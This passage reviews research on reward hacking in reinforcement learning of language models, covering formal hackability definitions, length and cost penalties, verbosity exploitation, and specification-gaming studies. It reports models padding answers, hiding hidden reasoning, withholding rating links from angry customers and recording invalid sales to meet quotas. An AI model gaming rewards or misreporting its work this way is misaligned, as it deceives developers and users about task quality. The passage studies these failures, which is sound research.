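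A trained policy differs from an employee in several ways:

- **Effort:** In the economic model, the tasks compete for the worker's limited attention. A policy doesn't get tired, but reasoning uses the same tokens that a length penalty charges for, so the two goals still compete.
- **Fixed pay:** The builder does some good work for a fixed wage. A policy that receives the same reward for every rollout has an advantage of zero and learns nothing. The closest equivalent is to remove the cost term and keep the reward for correctness.
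- **Conditional rewards:** The wage in the model adds a separate payment for each measure. A developer can instead reward brevity only when the answer is correct, which protects the qualities that the grader checks but not the others.
- **Learning:** The worker knows the contract and chooses the best response to it. A policy learns from the rollouts it happens to sample and can end up with less reward than before. The theory therefore helps to explain gaming, but not failed training.

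The theory is about which tasks are easy to measure, and these can concern quality as well as cost. Test scores, for example, measure quality, and Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

### When a reward can be gamed at all

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. A proxy is the reward used in training, and the true reward represents what the developer wants. The two are *hackable* if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

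$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals of the two rewards. In other words, switching from one policy to the other can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

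The robot has only eight possible policies, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition that rules out some very simple sets. With only two policies, for example, an unhackable proxy that is not constant must rank them as the true reward does, unless the true reward scores them equally.

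If a policy can vary its probabilities continuously, as a language model can, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not avoid the problem. The proof assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current state and action, so it applies to language models only approximately.

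A cost term can be hackable even if it measures the cost perfectly. In an earlier example, 4,000 tokens of reasoning gave the right answer 30% of the time, and an immediate guess was right 5% of the time. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the developer and each token has an actual cost of 0.00005. Reasoning is then worth 0.10 and guessing 0.05. If the reward subtracts 0.0001 per token, twice the actual cost, reasoning scores −0.10 and guessing still scores 0.05, so the reward favours the worse policy.

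This result does not show that cost terms are easier to exploit than quality terms, because an imperfect quality term is hackable for the same reason. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward may not be hacked in practice. Training may never reach the policies that exploit it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes counting a policy as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than that of a base policy, such as the model before training. By that definition, AutoThink's final model probably isn't reward hacking, since in Gan and colleagues' tests it was more accurate than the original model and used half as many tokens. But its non-thinking answers still contained hidden reasoning, so a model can game one part of a reward and still be an improvement overall.

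### Quality terms that models exploit

Quality terms have long been exploited too. Reward models trained on human preferences tend to favour long answers, partly because human raters do. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes verbosity as the most common form of reward hacking in practice. The model learns to write answers that look more detailed or better formatted but are no more helpful.

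Their method trains a reward model to produce two scores, one that follows length and one that is independent of it. They use only the second for reinforcement learning. Subtracting a length penalty from an ordinary reward model's score also improved the quality of answers at a given length, but not as much. In this setting, the length penalty is a cost term that partly corrects an exploitable quality term.

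The problem persists. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that adds penalties as a model develops bad habits during training. On creative writing, the system introduced a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and had to reintroduce it at step 45.

Reward models can favour stranger features than length. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of their outputs to train later models, which developed the same habit.

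A quality term calculated by a fixed formula can have the same weakness. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions people express in videos. The reward compared the model's words with human labels and ignored synonyms. Listing more words raised the chance of a match, so the model produced long, redundant lists.

The team tried multiplying the reward by one of three factors whenever the model gave more words than the human label. If the label has $m$ words and the model gives $n$, the factors are

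$$\frac{1}{n-m+1}, \qquad \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

For a three-word label and a six-word answer, the three penalty factors are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. All three penalties stopped the long lists, but the strictest made the reward deteriorate. The score fell from 68.39 without a penalty to between 67.60 and 68.05 with one. Some of that drop may not reflect worse answers, since extra words could raise the score in testing as well as in training. The third formula also has a flaw when the label is a single word, because log 1 is zero and adding a second word to the answer therefore removes the whole reward.

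*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, none of which had a cost term. In one, a customer service agent could protect its rating by not sending the rating link to angry customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every frontier model exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version with more reinforcement learning exploited them 32% to 170% more often.

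Cost terms can also work for a long time without causing harm. In *Step-GRPO*'s experiment, the relative penalty more than halved the length while accuracy stayed near 82%. Lee and colleagues' uniform length penalty later caused a collapse, but at step 400 it had cut tokens by 41% and lowered accuracy by only two points.

### Comparisons under the same conditions

A fair comparison would train copies of the same model on the same tasks, some with a flaw in the cost term and others with a similar flaw in the quality term, and count how often the models exploited each flaw. No known study has done this.

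The *GDPO* experiments come closest to answering this question. One model's length reward rose faster than its correctness reward, but Liu and colleagues did not count exploits. Meeting the length limit was also much easier than solving the mathematics problems, so the result could reflect difficulty rather than a general difference between cost and quality terms.

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) shows that two efficiency terms can have different effects in the same setting. The study trained agents to gain higher privileges on Linux test systems. After 1,000 steps, agents rewarded only for success succeeded in 83% of tests. Adding a cost term raised this to 87%, while adding a bonus based on the number of rounds lowered it to 75%. Agents trained with both succeeded in 79%. Agents with the round bonus often tried familiar attacks before they had evidence that those attacks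 would work. Each figure comes from only 100 tests, so either drop linked to the bonus could be due to chance, but the drop was eight points both with and without the cost term.

Rates from separate studies cannot settle the question either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, and recommends reporting what was counted and whether the model could inspect the scoring code. For example, CUDA-L1's 32.8% is a share of programs, while the 94.2% in the experiment on non-thinking answers is the share of answers that contained certain words. Researchers are also more likely to publish a detailed account of a penalty that failed than of one that worked.

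The view that cost terms are easier to exploit than quality terms is an inference from individual cases. Those cases better support a narrower claim, that a reward is easy to exploit when a model can earn it without doing the task well. Many cost terms fit that description unless the developer ties them to correctness, but so do a preference for long answers and a score that rises with every extra emotion word.
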